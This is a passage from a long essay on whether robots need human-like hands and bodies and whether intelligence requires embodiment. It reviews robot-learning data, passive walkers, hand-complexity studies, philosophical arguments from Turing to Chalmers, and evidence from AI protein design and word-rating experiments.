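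Robots did better as this error fell. With 1,000 hours of human video, a robot with 22-degree-of-freedom hands completed an average of 30% of the steps in a set of difficult tasks, including separating one card from a deck and transferring liquid with a syringe. With 20,000 hours, it completed 71%. Every version also trained on robot demonstrations of each task, usually 100, so the video made the robot data more useful but did not replace it. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), the success rate on four tasks also rose with each increase in human video, from none to 7,831 hours, while the amount of robot data stayed the same.

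When Zheng and colleagues trained a model on wrist movements alone, without finger movements, it often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. This is evidence for the humanoid makers' argument, because a robot needs fingers to make full use of data on human finger movements. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* also cites a report by the company LiberAI that a more human-like robot gained more than a less human-like one from the same human data.

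But training on human video also helped a robot with three-fingered hands. Zheng and colleagues tested their model on a Unitree G1, a humanoid with shorter arms and hands with only seven degrees of freedom. The human video raised its success rate by more than 30 percentage points on both of its tasks, putting a pen in a bin and placing dishes in a rack. The model had also trained on some data from that robot, from which it learned how the different hand worked.

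A small amount of well-matched data can largely make up for a robot body that doesn't match a human one. Zheng and colleagues recorded about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks, with the same arrangement of cameras. After training on these recordings and the large video collection, the model learned to fold a shirt from a single robot demonstration and 100 human ones, and succeeded 88% of the time. Models without one or the other kind of training failed. Similarly, the humanoid maker 1X reports that after 900 hours of human video, its model had learned how objects are handled in general but was poor at generating video of 1X's own robot doing tasks, so the company added 70 hours of robot data.

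The ratio of human to robot data also matters. In a project called DexWild, a ratio of five to one worked worse than two to one. At smaller scales, replacing some robot data with human data can still help. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes an experiment in which two hours of robot data and one hour of human data worked better than three hours of robot data. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that models have now trained on up to a million hours of human video, and that human data has sometimes worked better than the same number of hours of robot data.

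Engineers can also make the person's hand more like the robot's. Generalist's handheld grippers do this, and *xiaomi robotics 1* describes how Xiaomi used similar devices to collect more than 100,000 hours of recordings. The robot has the same gripper the person was holding, so nobody has to guess how human fingers correspond to it. For hands with more fingers, *DexUMI* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a wearable frame that bridges the difference between how human and robot hands move and lets the wearer feel the object.

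Such devices take longer to put on than a camera, but their data can be better. In *LaST-HD* (2026), a model trained on 60 demonstrations recorded with a special glove scored 73%, while one trained on 60 bare-handed demonstrations scored 63%. People recorded the 60 glove demonstrations in the time it took to record 12 on the robot. The model trained on the glove data did 13% better than one trained on those 12, and about as well as one trained on 60 robot demonstrations.

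A robot with a human-like hand has an advantage in learning from ordinary video, especially for skills that depend on individual fingers. The advantage is largest for a company that has a lot of video and little robot data. A company that can pay people to work with its gripper can choose whatever gripper suits the job.

### Walking without a motor

Even with perfect data, some bodies are easier to control than others, because a body's shape, springiness and weight can partly control its movement without any calculation. Researchers call this morphological computation. A spring and hinge, for example, can close a door without a sensor or motor.

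The best-known examples are machines that walk down a gentle slope. The engineer Tad McGeer described one in *Passive Dynamic Walking* (1990). Its legs swung like pendulums, and gravity supplied the energy. To stop it from falling sideways, McGeer gave it an outer pair of legs that moved together, like a person's crutches, and inner legs that swung between them. It had no knees, so it needed small motors to lift its feet clear of the ground, but the motors did not drive it forward. He later built a machine with knees that bent by themselves as the legs swung.

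Such a machine keeps a steady pace because its errors shrink. A simple model of the process is a wheel with spokes but no rim, rolling from one spoke to the next. Each time a spoke hits the ground, the wheel loses some of its energy of movement. Between impacts, it gains a fixed amount by moving down the slope:

energy before the next impact = cos²(*θ*) × energy before this impact + energy from the slope

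Here *θ* is the angle between neighbouring spokes, corresponding to the angle between the walker's legs. At 30 degrees, cos²(*θ*) is 0.75, so each impact removes a quarter of the energy. If a push makes the wheel go too fast, the wheel loses more energy than usual at the next impact, and if it is too slow, it loses less. A quarter of the error disappears at each step without anything measuring the speed or calculating a correction, and after five steps less than a quarter remains. A push that is too hard can still knock the machine over, and one that slows it too much can stop it.

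*Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three robots that walk on level ground, using small motors in place of the downhill slope that powers passive walkers. One, from Cornell University, pushed off with its ankles. Its only sensors detected when a foot touched the ground, and its controller only switched motors on and off. Its cost of transport, the energy used per unit of weight and distance, was about 0.2, compared with an estimated 3.2 for Honda's ASIMO. Another, from MIT, learned to walk in under 20 minutes, partly because the mechanics of its body produced most of the walking motion.

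Passive walkers like McGeer's make it hard to treat the body and the policy as separate, since changing the length of a leg can serve the same purpose as changing a program. But these robots are simple because they do very little. A leg whose weight and length suit one walking speed helps little on stairs and not at all when a robot is standing at a sink. The walkers also did not copy the human body closely. They kept only the features that made their legs swing well, and McGeer's outer and inner legs have no human equivalent.

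On a flat floor, a wheeled base is better than legs. It doesn't need to balance, and its wheels hold up the robot's weight without any effort from a motor. Human legs suit an animal that has to cross rough ground, climb and run. A robot with a narrower job may need a different body to suit that job as well.

### Springs and soft fingers

Some of the control of human movement also happens in the muscles themselves. Landing from a jump stretches the leg muscles, and a muscle resists more strongly the faster it is stretched. A hard landing therefore produces more resistance than a soft one before any nerve signal has reached the spinal cord.

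In *Quantifying control effort of biological and technical movements*, Haeufle, Günther and colleagues (2014) measured how many bits of sensor information a controller needs to produce a movement. For example, reading a signal once provides four bits if it can take one of 16 equally likely values. When two bodies perform the same movement, the body whose controller needs less information is doing more of the control itself.

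Haeufle and colleagues applied their measure to computer models of hopping. A model with a muscle and a simple reflex needed 32 bits, while one with an electric motor and a standard controller needed 660, about 20 times as much. The two models had different controllers as well as different actuators, so the muscle may not account for the whole difference. The motor model also lacked a spring, which would have done some of the work. The result supports giving robots muscle-like actuators but not human proportions, since other animals, such as dogs, also have muscles in their legs.

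A soft robot finger, like one with a single motor for several joints, takes the shape of an apple by itself, so a policy only has to close it. The fingertip also flattens against the apple, spreading the force and making a bruise less likely. With a rigid finger, the policy would need a good estimate of the apple's shape, and an error of a few millimetres could make the finger miss the apple or press too hard.

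*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* describes several hands that make use of this. The Pisa/IIT SoftHand can grasp many objects securely with one actuator. RBO Hand 3, which uses air pressure to bend its soft fingers, has 16 independently controlled movements and performed every grasp on a standard list of human grasps. Springs can also help hands with more rigid parts. The Awiwi hand, from the German Aerospace Center, withstood a blow from a 500-gram hammer. By storing energy in its springs, it also moved its fingers more than five times as fast as its motors could alone.

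Some of these hands have five fingers, but they benefit mainly from being springy. This fits Fabisch and colleagues' advice to put softness and robustness first, which amounts to copying the human hand's function rather than its appearance.

### What 125 papers found about robot hands

Fabisch and colleagues based this advice partly on a review of 125 papers published between 2019 and 2025, which covered 93 different hands. They recorded how many fingers, degrees of freedom and actuators each hand had, which sensors it used, and whether it had features such as an opposable thumb. They then noted whether each hand had been shown performing each kind of task in a published classification, which includes pushing a coin, turning a doorknob and writing. For in-hand manipulation, they also counted the independent ways the hand could move or turn the object, up to six.

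The table gives Spearman's correlations between these features for individual hands. Spearman's correlation compares rankings. It is 1 if the hand with the most fingers also has the most skills and so on down the list, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. An asterisk marks correlations that were statistically significant, meaning unlikely to be due to chance alone.

| Feature | Range of tasks (89–93 hands) | In-hand movement, contact points shifting (30–31 hands) | In-hand movement, contact points fixed (14–15 hands) |
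|---|---|---|---|
| Fingers | 0.44* | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Degrees of freedom | 0.50* | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Actuators | 0.37* | 0.40 | 0.03 |

Complex robot hands have performed a wider range of tasks than simple ones, but Fabisch and colleagues found no significant link between a hand's complexity and in-hand manipulation. They conclude that in-hand manipulation "does not benefit" from a humanlike hand.

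The numbers don't justify such a firm conclusion. For actuators, the correlation with in-hand movement when contact points shift (0.40) is slightly higher than the correlation with the range of tasks (0.37). Only the second is significant, mainly because it comes from 89 hands and the first from only 30. With 15 hands, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.51 to be significant, even before applying the stricter standard that Fabisch and colleagues rightly used because they ran many tests. Their data is compatible with anything from no benefit to a fairly large one.

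The link with the range of tasks is better established, but it doesn't show that extra fingers caused the extra skills. A laboratory may buy a complex hand because it wants to study many tasks. A team with a simple gripper may never have tried to turn a doorknob, and the review would then count that as a task the gripper had not performed. Fabisch and colleagues acknowledge that most hands can probably do more than anyone has published. They also couldn't compare how well hands performed a task, so a hand that turned a doorknob once in ten attempts would count the same as one that never failed.

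The review excluded soft fingers and suction, as well as papers that showed only simple pinch grasps. It therefore can't show whether a human-like hand would be better than a suction cup or a soft gripper. It also scored hands by counting their parts, not by how human they looked, so a hand with 20 joints in a strange arrangement would have scored as highly as one that copied a person's.

An experiment that gave several hands the same tasks and the same amount of training would be more convincing. The closest is a Xiaomi study of 1,827 factory procedures, described in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*. Hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom averaged 15% to 38% higher success at stable grasping than hands with 6 to 15, and the gains diminished beyond 23. That suggests a hand about as complex as a person's is a sensible choice for factory work. But Xiaomi makes a hand with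 21 degrees of freedom, and the study was not a controlled academic experiment.

Individual cases in the review are more informative than its averages, because a single success shows that a simple hand can do something. One gripper with two fingers and a single actuator could move an object in three independent ways by pressing it against nearby surfaces, which served as an extra finger. Three other hands controlled all six movements of an object with only four actuators. Unlike a human hand, they had three or four fingers arranged in a circle or in opposing pairs. When people turn a round object with more than three fingers, the fingers can get in each other's way.

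Other cases suggest that the human hand has too few fingers. Most people need both hands to tie their shoelaces, but people born with six fully working fingers on a hand can do it with one hand. Only one paper in the review involved a robot hand with more than five fingers, so engineers have barely explored the idea. An extra finger would have a drawback for a robot that learns from people, because almost no video would show how to use it.

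## Arguments that intelligence needs a body

Long before language models existed, people defended both the learning claim (that a system must interact physically with the world to become intelligent) and the constitutive claim (that a body is part of what intelligence is). Their arguments rest on different premises, and some require much less of a body than others.

Brooks recounts that Alan Turing, in the 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, thought the sure way to make a thinking machine was to take a man and replace all his parts with machinery. The machine would have cameras, microphones, wheels and mechanical hands, and it would "roam the countryside" to find things out for itself. Turing set the idea aside because the machine would be enormous, slow to build and dangerous to the public, and would still have no experience of food, sex or sport. He proposed starting with a brain that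 had little or no body and trying it on games, languages, codes and mathematics.

Turing's reason for starting with a machine without a body was practical, so it isn't an argument that bodies are unnecessary. He suspected that such a machine couldn't learn languages because doing so depended too much on senses and movement. He was wrong about that, since language models have learned languages without bodies.

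### Skill without rules

AI programs in the early 1970s followed rules that programmers had written. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that such programs could never have everyday intelligence, because it depends on know-how that nobody can write down as rules. A rule such as "brake when the car ahead is close" needs another rule for what counts as close, which needs another for rain, and so on. Dreyfus argued that people can do without such rules because their bodies, needs and years of practice make the important things in a situation stand out.

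Dreyfus was largely right about the limits of explicit rules, and the robots that fold towels today learned from demonstrations instead. But his argument doesn't rule out computers that learn. A neural network follows explicit rules only in its arithmetic, so it can learn to fold a towel without anyone writing down what makes one flat.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) suggests that the gap between knowing facts and having know-how is small in language models, because researchers can adapt a text-trained model to control a body with only brief training. This seems too optimistic for skilled handling of objects, since the ordinary vision-and-language model that Physical Intelligence trained on household tasks never completed any of them.

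The remaining part of Dreyfus's argument supports the learning claim for physical skills, but it doesn't show that a system needs those skills to prove theorems or write contracts.

### Intelligence built from the bottom up

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argued against the view that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols. He proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world. Such a system must have sensors and actuators, and typed input and output are not enough. Brooks argued that a robot needs little or no internal map if it senses its surroundings often enough, because "the world is its own best model" and is always complete and up to date.

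His robot Allen, for example, treated every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, and an obstacle at half the distance pushed four times as hard. Allen added up the pushes to work out which way to move, so it sat in the middle of a room until someone approached and then scurried away. A second layer of control made it set off in a random direction every ten seconds or so, and a third made it head for distant places. Allen seemed to have goals, although much of what it did came from simple reactions.

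Brooks also argued from evolution. If the 3.5 billion years since the first cells were a single day, then by his dates people would appear in the last minute or so, and writing in the last eighth of a second. He concluded that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can move around and react to its surroundings.

But how long something took to evolve doesn't show that intelligence depends on it. Going by the same dates, photosynthetic plants took a billion years to evolve from single cells, and nobody thinks AI needs photosynthesis. Brooks considered the opposite reading, that symbols were the breakthrough and AI could start with them. He rejected it because mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his. That was good evidence about robots in 1990, but it didn't show much about systems that do mathematics.

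In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) agreed that a creature can do a surprising amount without reasoning, but argued that it can go only so far without concepts. The robot Allen, for example, could avoid a chair but could not decide to buy one next week. Brooks had made a similar case in *Intelligence without Representation*. In a later passage quoted in Jordanous's 2020 history of that paper, he complained that critics thought he rejected representation altogether. He mainly opposed the assumption that a robot needs an objective inner model that matches the world object by object.

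The most damaging evidence against the physical grounding hypothesis comes from Brooks. In his 2025 essay on dexterity, he acknowledges that language models became fluent and able to answer general questions "with none of the long expected grounding" in the world. They did this with typed input and output, which he had ruled out in 1990. He hasn't abandoned embodied intelligence, though, and Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that Brooks recently republished a 2011 paper arguing for it.

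Brooks argues that engineers have to develop intelligence through contact with the world, which is close to the learning claim. His argument also supports the constitutive claim for robots like Allen, because a robot that uses the world as its model has almost nothing left to think with if it loses its sensors.

### Symbols and the senses

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the example of someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols they don't understand. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that the problem is how a system's symbols can have meaning of their own, rather than only the meaning that people read into them.

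*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) sets out Harnad's solution to the problem of how words get their meaning. The senses first produce copies of what reaches them, which let a person tell two things apart. The mind then reduces these copies to the features that identify a category and gives the category a name. On this account, only a basic vocabulary has to come from the senses, because people can combine those words to produce the rest of the language. In Harnad's example, someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from words alone.

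Harnad's 1990 argument was about programs that manipulate symbols, not neural networks. He has since extended it to language models, including those trained on pictures. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) reports him as saying that such a model has only swapped its dictionary for one that explains Chinese words with images, which the model also encodes as statistics. But an eye also encodes images, as nerve signals, so it is hard to see why encoding would disqualify a camera and not an eye. The important difference might be that people can move and look again, but a camera on a motorised mount can do that too.

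Some roboticists doubt that the symbol grounding problem is a real one. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls the problem ill-posed because it assumes that minds are symbol systems.

### Thinking without senses

The most direct reply to Harnad is that a mind could think without any senses. Chalmers defends this possibility against the thesis that a being can think only if it has had the capacity to sense. Like the learning claim, that thesis allows a being to lose its senses and keep thinking. A stricter version, closer to the constitutive claim, requires senses, or at least mental images, at the time of thinking.

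In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created floating in the air, with his sight covered and his limbs apart so that he could feel nothing. The man would still know that he existed. Chalmers asks whether there could be a similar "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or mental images. He starts with arithmetic, arguing that if such a being could judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes, then thought doesn't always need senses.

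Chalmers finds no contradiction in the idea of a pure thinker, a being that can think but cannot sense, and looks for a theory of the mind that would rule it out. Several theories hold that thought depends on the senses, the body, movement or the surroundings. Each has a weak version, which applies to some thoughts, and a strong version, which applies to all of them. Chalmers argues that the evidence favours the weak versions, and that only a strong version would make a pure thinker impossible.

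A pure thinker could not fully grasp *red*, *loud* or *painful*, or know how to ride a bicycle. It could handle space as mathematics but perhaps not as people experience it. It could think about numbers, causes and possible laws of nature, but not about water or any particular person. Adding language would fill many of these gaps, though the system would still lack a full concept of *red*. If it read enough about Barack Obama, it could think about him, much as people think about someone they know only from newspapers, because the words trace back to him.

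Chalmers calls his argument a brisk overview, not a decisive case. It relies on being able to conceive of a pure thinker, but researchers might yet discover that all thinking depends on something only the senses provide. He also doesn't explain how a pure thinker would come to exist. He thinks a person born without any working senses would very probably never learn to think, so his argument doesn't challenge the claim that humans need senses to learn to think.

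Another case he mentions is a bigger problem for the learning claim. In it, an exact copy of an experienced thinker has never sensed anything itself. Copying a robot's trained network into a computer without a body would produce something similar. If the copy can think, the robot's experience was only a way of producing the right network, and another kind of training might produce it too.

### Concepts shaped by the body

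The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in 1999 that even abstract concepts come from bodily experience, through metaphor. People describe understanding as grasping and time as movement through space. They connect *more* with *up*, probably because adding to a pile makes it higher. If abstract thought depends on these metaphors, a system that has never held or piled up anything lacks the experience it needs to form abstract concepts.

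Their evidence is about people, however, and a machine might form the same concepts in another way. Text is full of these metaphors, so a model can learn from it that prices rise and that an idea can slip away. The argument works only if using such metaphors properly requires bodily experience. Chalmers reports that the evidence strongly favours the view that mathematical concepts don't belong to any one sense. Even the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who holds that human concepts are sensory, allows that an AI might have concepts of another kind.

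Lakoff and Johnson's work mainly supports the learning claim, because a person who already has a concept of grasping could presumably keep it after losing their hands. The neurologist Antonio Damasio offers better evidence for the constitutive claim. He described patients who could still reason logically but made poor decisions because bodily signals no longer guided them. They had grown up with normal bodies, so a lack of bodily experience can't explain their poor decisions.

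But Damasio's patients had brains that evolved to use those signals, and a machine designed without them might not need them. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that staying alive is just a difficult, long-lasting goal in a changing environment. On their view, a hard enough goal in a rich enough digital environment could serve the same purpose.

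Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, turns these ideas into an "embodiment constraint". He argues that physical limits, the energy needed to live and the link between sensing and moving are part of intelligence, not accidents of how humans evolved. He applies the constraint even to robots that have trained on their own movements, because most of them get their concepts from text and web images before they get a body. Bakshi calls this a "developmental inversion" because children do the reverse.

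Whether someone reads about a thing before experiencing it matters only if the order changes what they end up knowing. Medical students often read about a heart murmur before they hear one, and they still learn what it is. Bakshi concedes that the strong claim that a system without a body cannot achieve general intelligence goes beyond the evidence. He claims only that bodies provide some mental structures that language training alone can't.

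As a test, he also predicts that no single new model will make similar gains in both physical tasks and formal reasoning with the same weights and no task-specific training. Such a model would count against his view that these abilities need separate advances, but the shortage of robot data would explain its absence just as well as the embodiment constraint would.

### Every agreed example has a body

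*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, points out that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. It adds that complex behaviour in animals such as octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with human behaviour. It therefore hypothesises that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient.

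All existing intelligent agents have bodies, but they also have DNA, are made of cells, and descend from the same ancient organisms. They are closer to one example than to many independent ones, so they can't show which of their shared features intelligence needs. Ma and Narayanan make the same objection, arguing that the fact that every existing intelligent agent is a living organism does not make a body a requirement.

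Relying on "agreed" examples of general intelligence can also make the argument circular. Fellous and colleagues suggest that language models may already show *simulated* general intelligence, and that a body may be the key to *actual* general intelligence. If people refuse to count a system as intelligent because it has no body, every agreed example will have a body, no matter what bodiless systems can do.

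Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence does not need a body. They define intelligence as the ability to have goals, predict, understand causes and learn from experience. All of these except prediction require what they call grounding, meaning that the system's symbols have consistent links to something outside them. To learn about causes, for instance, an agent has to act and see what changes, but it can do this in a digital environment.

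One example is an AI agent on a server that has to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It could sell code fixes and small programs online, keep notes in files, track which work paid best and do more of it. A person would transfer money and pass identity checks, but only on the agent's instructions.

This example is persuasive about goals and learning, but the conclusion depends heavily on how intelligence is defined. The four abilities in the definition don't include handling objects, and Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. They also concede that AI will probably arise first in systems with bodies, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build.

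The two papers disagree less than their titles and conclusions suggest, because they define "embodied" differently. Fellous and colleagues count simulated systems as embodied if they sense and act on their surroundings, whereas Ma and Narayanan use the word only for things located in physical space. An intelligent creature that grew up entirely inside a simulation would therefore be consistent with both theories.

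### Problems that words cannot solve

In the essay *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), Brown University computer scientist Benjamin Spiegel argues that a truly general system must be able to solve physical problems such as repairing a car, untying a knot or preparing food. These problems don't reduce to symbols. Sweeping a floor, unlike playing Othello, can't be done with pen and paper. He concludes that joining separate models of text, images and action will not produce AGI, and that developers should build systems around interaction with the world from the start.

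He starts from a definition that leads to the performance claim. Someone who accepts Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, which excludes handling objects, can agree that sweeping requires more than words and still deny that AGI must be able to sweep.

Spiegel also argues that language models lack real understanding of the world. He thinks they have probably memorised very complex rules about which words go together. His example is the sentence "The fridge is in the apple", which people reject because they know fridges are bigger than apples. A model could instead reject it by learning a special grammar rule that allows apples in fridges but not fridges in apples. Spiegel points out that a model trained on Othello moves learned rules of this sort, some of which don't hold in every game.

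The fridge example, however, weakens Spiegel's argument. A language with 10,000 nouns has 100 million ordered pairs, and a model that learned what fits inside what pair by pair would need a rule for each. If it learned roughly how big each thing is, it would need only 10,000 sizes. Spiegel says that a model tends to learn whatever is easiest, which here is a small piece of knowledge about the world. Real models probably learn a mixture of such knowledge and unreliable shortcuts.

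Multimodal models have had mixed results in robotics. GPT-6 Astra's trouble with placing mugs fits Spiegel's prediction. But the model got much better at pulling out a key once it had touch images, so combining different kinds of input can help with physical tasks.

In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) add that people would not find a language-only system convincing as AGI, because there is no accepted test for AGI and the judgment is subjective. That may predict public opinion well, but a system can have an ability before anyone is convinced of it.

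### Substitutes for a physical body

A physical robot is only one way to connect an AI to the world. An AI could also control a simulated body, watch a live camera feed, or run laboratory instruments, for example by heating a sample and measuring how its colour changes. The table shows which arguments each option would satisfy.

| Argument | Claim it supports | Simulated body | Camera feed | Laboratory instruments |
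|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus: skill comes from practice | Learning | Partly | No | For laboratory skills |
| Brooks: intelligence is built on sensing and acting | Learning and constitutive | No | No | Partly |
| Harnad: symbols need the senses | Mainly learning | Disputed | Yes, by his 1990 solution | For what they measure |
| Lakoff and Johnson: concepts come from the body | Mainly learning | Yes | Partly | Very little |
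| Damasio: bodily signals guide decisions | Constitutive | If it includes internal signals | No | No |
| Bakshi: physical limits are part of intelligence | Constitutive, but he settles for less | Partly | No | Partly |
| Fellous and colleagues: every agreed example has a body | Either | Yes | No | Probably |
| Spiegel: AGI must solve physical problems | Performance and learning | For learning only | No | For a few tasks |

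A simulated body fails Brooks's test because a simulation is a model of the world and leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of. The problem for Harnad is that a system trained in simulation would connect the word "horse" to computer graphics rather than to horses. But a child who has seen horses only in picture books knows roughly what the word means, so this may not matter much.

A camera feed meets fewer of the requirements because it only lets a system watch. Laboratory instruments let the system intervene and see the result, which Ma and Narayanan say is necessary for understanding causes. The system would learn little about balance or grasping from these instruments, but it could learn a great deal of chemistry without either.

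Software offers another substitute. In *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed testing agents in operating systems and databases, where experiments cost less and are easier to repeat. Unlike a simulated kitchen, an operating system is a real environment, where an agent's mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file, have real effects. Testing in software wouldn't satisfy Brooks's demand for physical sensors, but it does answer his complaint that artificial environments are simplified copies of real ones.

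### From a body to a human-like body

Even if intelligence needs a body, it may not need hardware as good as a human body. To show that it does, an argument would also have to establish that a body below some level of strength, dexterity or sensitivity can't support the necessary learning or thinking. None of these arguments establishes such a level.

Brooks comes closest to setting a hardware requirement when he writes that in a physically grounded system every shortcut directly affects competence. This suggests that better sensors and actuators would help, but it sets no minimum. Two of his robots, Tom and Jerry, were toy cars with four sensors each, which could detect only whether something was near. Their whole control program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. Turing's machine man had wheels, and nothing in Brooks's 1990 argument required a humanoid either, although his group began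 building one, called Cog, in 1992.

Fellous and colleagues use dolphins and octopuses to argue that intelligence needs a body. Dolphins have no hands and octopuses have no bones, so if these animals are evidence for that claim, they are also evidence that the body can be very different from a human's.

Lakoff and Johnson do give a reason for the body to resemble a human one. If concepts come from bodily experience, a system that had lived only in weightlessness might not connect *more* with *up*, and one without hands might not think of understanding as grasping. This suggests that human-like concepts need human-like experience, but a different set of concepts might be just as general. The argument also concerns the body's layout more than its quality. A slow, weak gripper with no sense of touch can still hold things and let them go, and so can a simulated one. Harnad's argument likewise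 requires suitable senses, such as a colour camera for learning *red*, but not strong fingers or durable tendons.

Only Spiegel's argument requires the hardware to perform at a certain level, because a machine that repairs cars has to be able to turn the bolts. These requirements come from the tasks rather than from a theory of intelligence, and they don't always require a humanlike design. A robot with two simple grippers can make a sandwich, and a suction cup can lift a box better than fingers can.

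## What minds with little physical interaction can do

If intelligence depends on physical interaction, a mind that has had little of it should be worse at thinking as well as at moving. AI models trained on text and pictures are the most extreme test, because they have never moved anything themselves. Researchers have also studied people who have never been able to use their arms or faces, and kittens that saw the world only while something else moved them.

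### Designs that only a laboratory can test

AI models without bodies now produce research-level mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the view that abstract thought must develop from sensing and moving. But a body should help less in mathematics than in most subjects, because a reader or a computer program can check a proof without touching anything.

Biology depends more on the physical world. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes models that design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a shape. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 had to design small proteins that would bind to a chosen spot on one of five human proteins. For one of the five, the model first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes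 and amino acids that would allow this fit. A partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 designs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that 35 of them, or 10.9%, showed evidence of binding.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), specialised biology models supplied the amino-acid sequences for these GPT-6 designs and chose which candidates to test. RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper, although that rate and GPT-6's come from separate experiments. In a second test, GPT-6 redesigned the target-binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound their targets.

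A protein made at random would almost never bind to a chosen target, so the model had learned a good deal about how molecules behave without ever handling any. But reasoning alone was evidently not enough to tell good designs from bad ones, since 287 of the designs that were made didn't bind. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributes the slower arrival of AI's major gains in biology than in mathematics and physics to this dependence on laboratory work.

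An AI can contribute to laboratory work without a humanoid robot or joint-by-joint control of any robot. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes an automated laboratory that ran GPT-5's experiments on making a protein more cheaply outside living cells. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 extra ingredients, and several of them ended up in the best mixtures. Of the 480 trays of samples it designed, two had serious flaws. In one, it changed a fixed volume to make room for more ingredients. In the other, a unit conversion error produced a tray that contained only two sugars and made no protein. A software check could catch both bookkeeping errors, and neither suggests that GPT-5 needed hands to plan the work. However, the project covered only one protein and one production method.

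These results weaken the learning claim, at least for intellectual work. They don't affect the performance claim, because a model that can design a protein still can't load a dishwasher. They also make the general form of the constitutive claim harder to defend, because its supporters have to argue either that designing a protein takes no real intelligence or that the body matters only for other kinds of thinking.

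Supporters of the learning claim can better reply that these models rely on other people's physical experience. Biologists spent decades growing, mixing and measuring things before a model could learn from the results. Intelligence may need physical interaction somewhere in its history, even if someone else did the interacting. But an AI that can learn from other people's interaction needs access to the results, and perhaps to a laboratory, more than a better robot hand.

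### Rating words without a body

A model that does expert work may still lack knowledge about the physical world that every person has. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps by comparing how models and people rate words.

The human ratings came from two surveys. In the first, 829 people rated words on general features, such as whether a word stands for something good or bad, how exciting it is and how easy it is to picture. In the second, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses (including sensations inside the body) and through movements of five body parts. *Flower*, for example, gets one rating for smell and another for actions of the hand and arm. Xu and colleagues compared the general ratings for all 5,553 words in the first survey, and the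 bodily ratings for the 4,442 words that appeared in both.

Xu and colleagues gave the same questions to four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replied to questions about senses and movements that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers changed the wording to ask how much human beings experience what each word refers to. The test shows what a model has learned about human experience, so a high score doesn't imply that the model experiences anything.

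People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well those people agreed with each other. A model passed a feature if its agreement was not clearly lower. The table shows how many features each model passed.

| Kind of feature | Number of features | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
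| Senses | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's title fits the other three models better than GPT-4. For touch and for movements of the hand and arm, GPT-4's ratings agreed with individual people's ratings slightly more than those people's ratings agreed with each other. This is less impressive than it sounds, because one person's ratings are erratic and a model trained on the writing of millions of people has learned something closer to an average.

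When Xu and colleagues averaged the human ratings before comparing them with GPT-4's, the correlation was 0.93 for whether a word stands for something good or bad, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for the hand and arm. The correlations for bodily features were therefore lower than those for the best general ones. But the correlation was only 0.64 for how exciting a word is, and rating excitement doesn't require a hand. On a separate set of human ratings about grasping, GPT-4's correlation was 0.88.

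Xu and colleagues also used the ratings to compare how models and people relate words to each other. Pasta, for example, is more like noodles than like roses, even though pasta and roses both have a strong smell. For every pair of words, the researchers calculated how far apart a model's ratings were, then checked whether the same pairs were far apart in each person's ratings. The correlations for the two OpenAI models averaged about 0.40 for the general features, 0.39 for the senses and 0.19 for movement. The two Google models averaged about 0.31, 0.08 and 0.09. Movement was clearly the weakest area for OpenAI's models, while Google's did about as badly on the senses as on movement.

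Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness on movement. One is that people seldom describe their movements in writing, so there is little text to learn from. The other is that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body than knowledge of colour does. Better descriptions or enough video should close the gap if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is. The ratings can't separate the two, because a model trained on very little text about torsos would make similar mistakes to a model that needed a torso.

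### What training on images added

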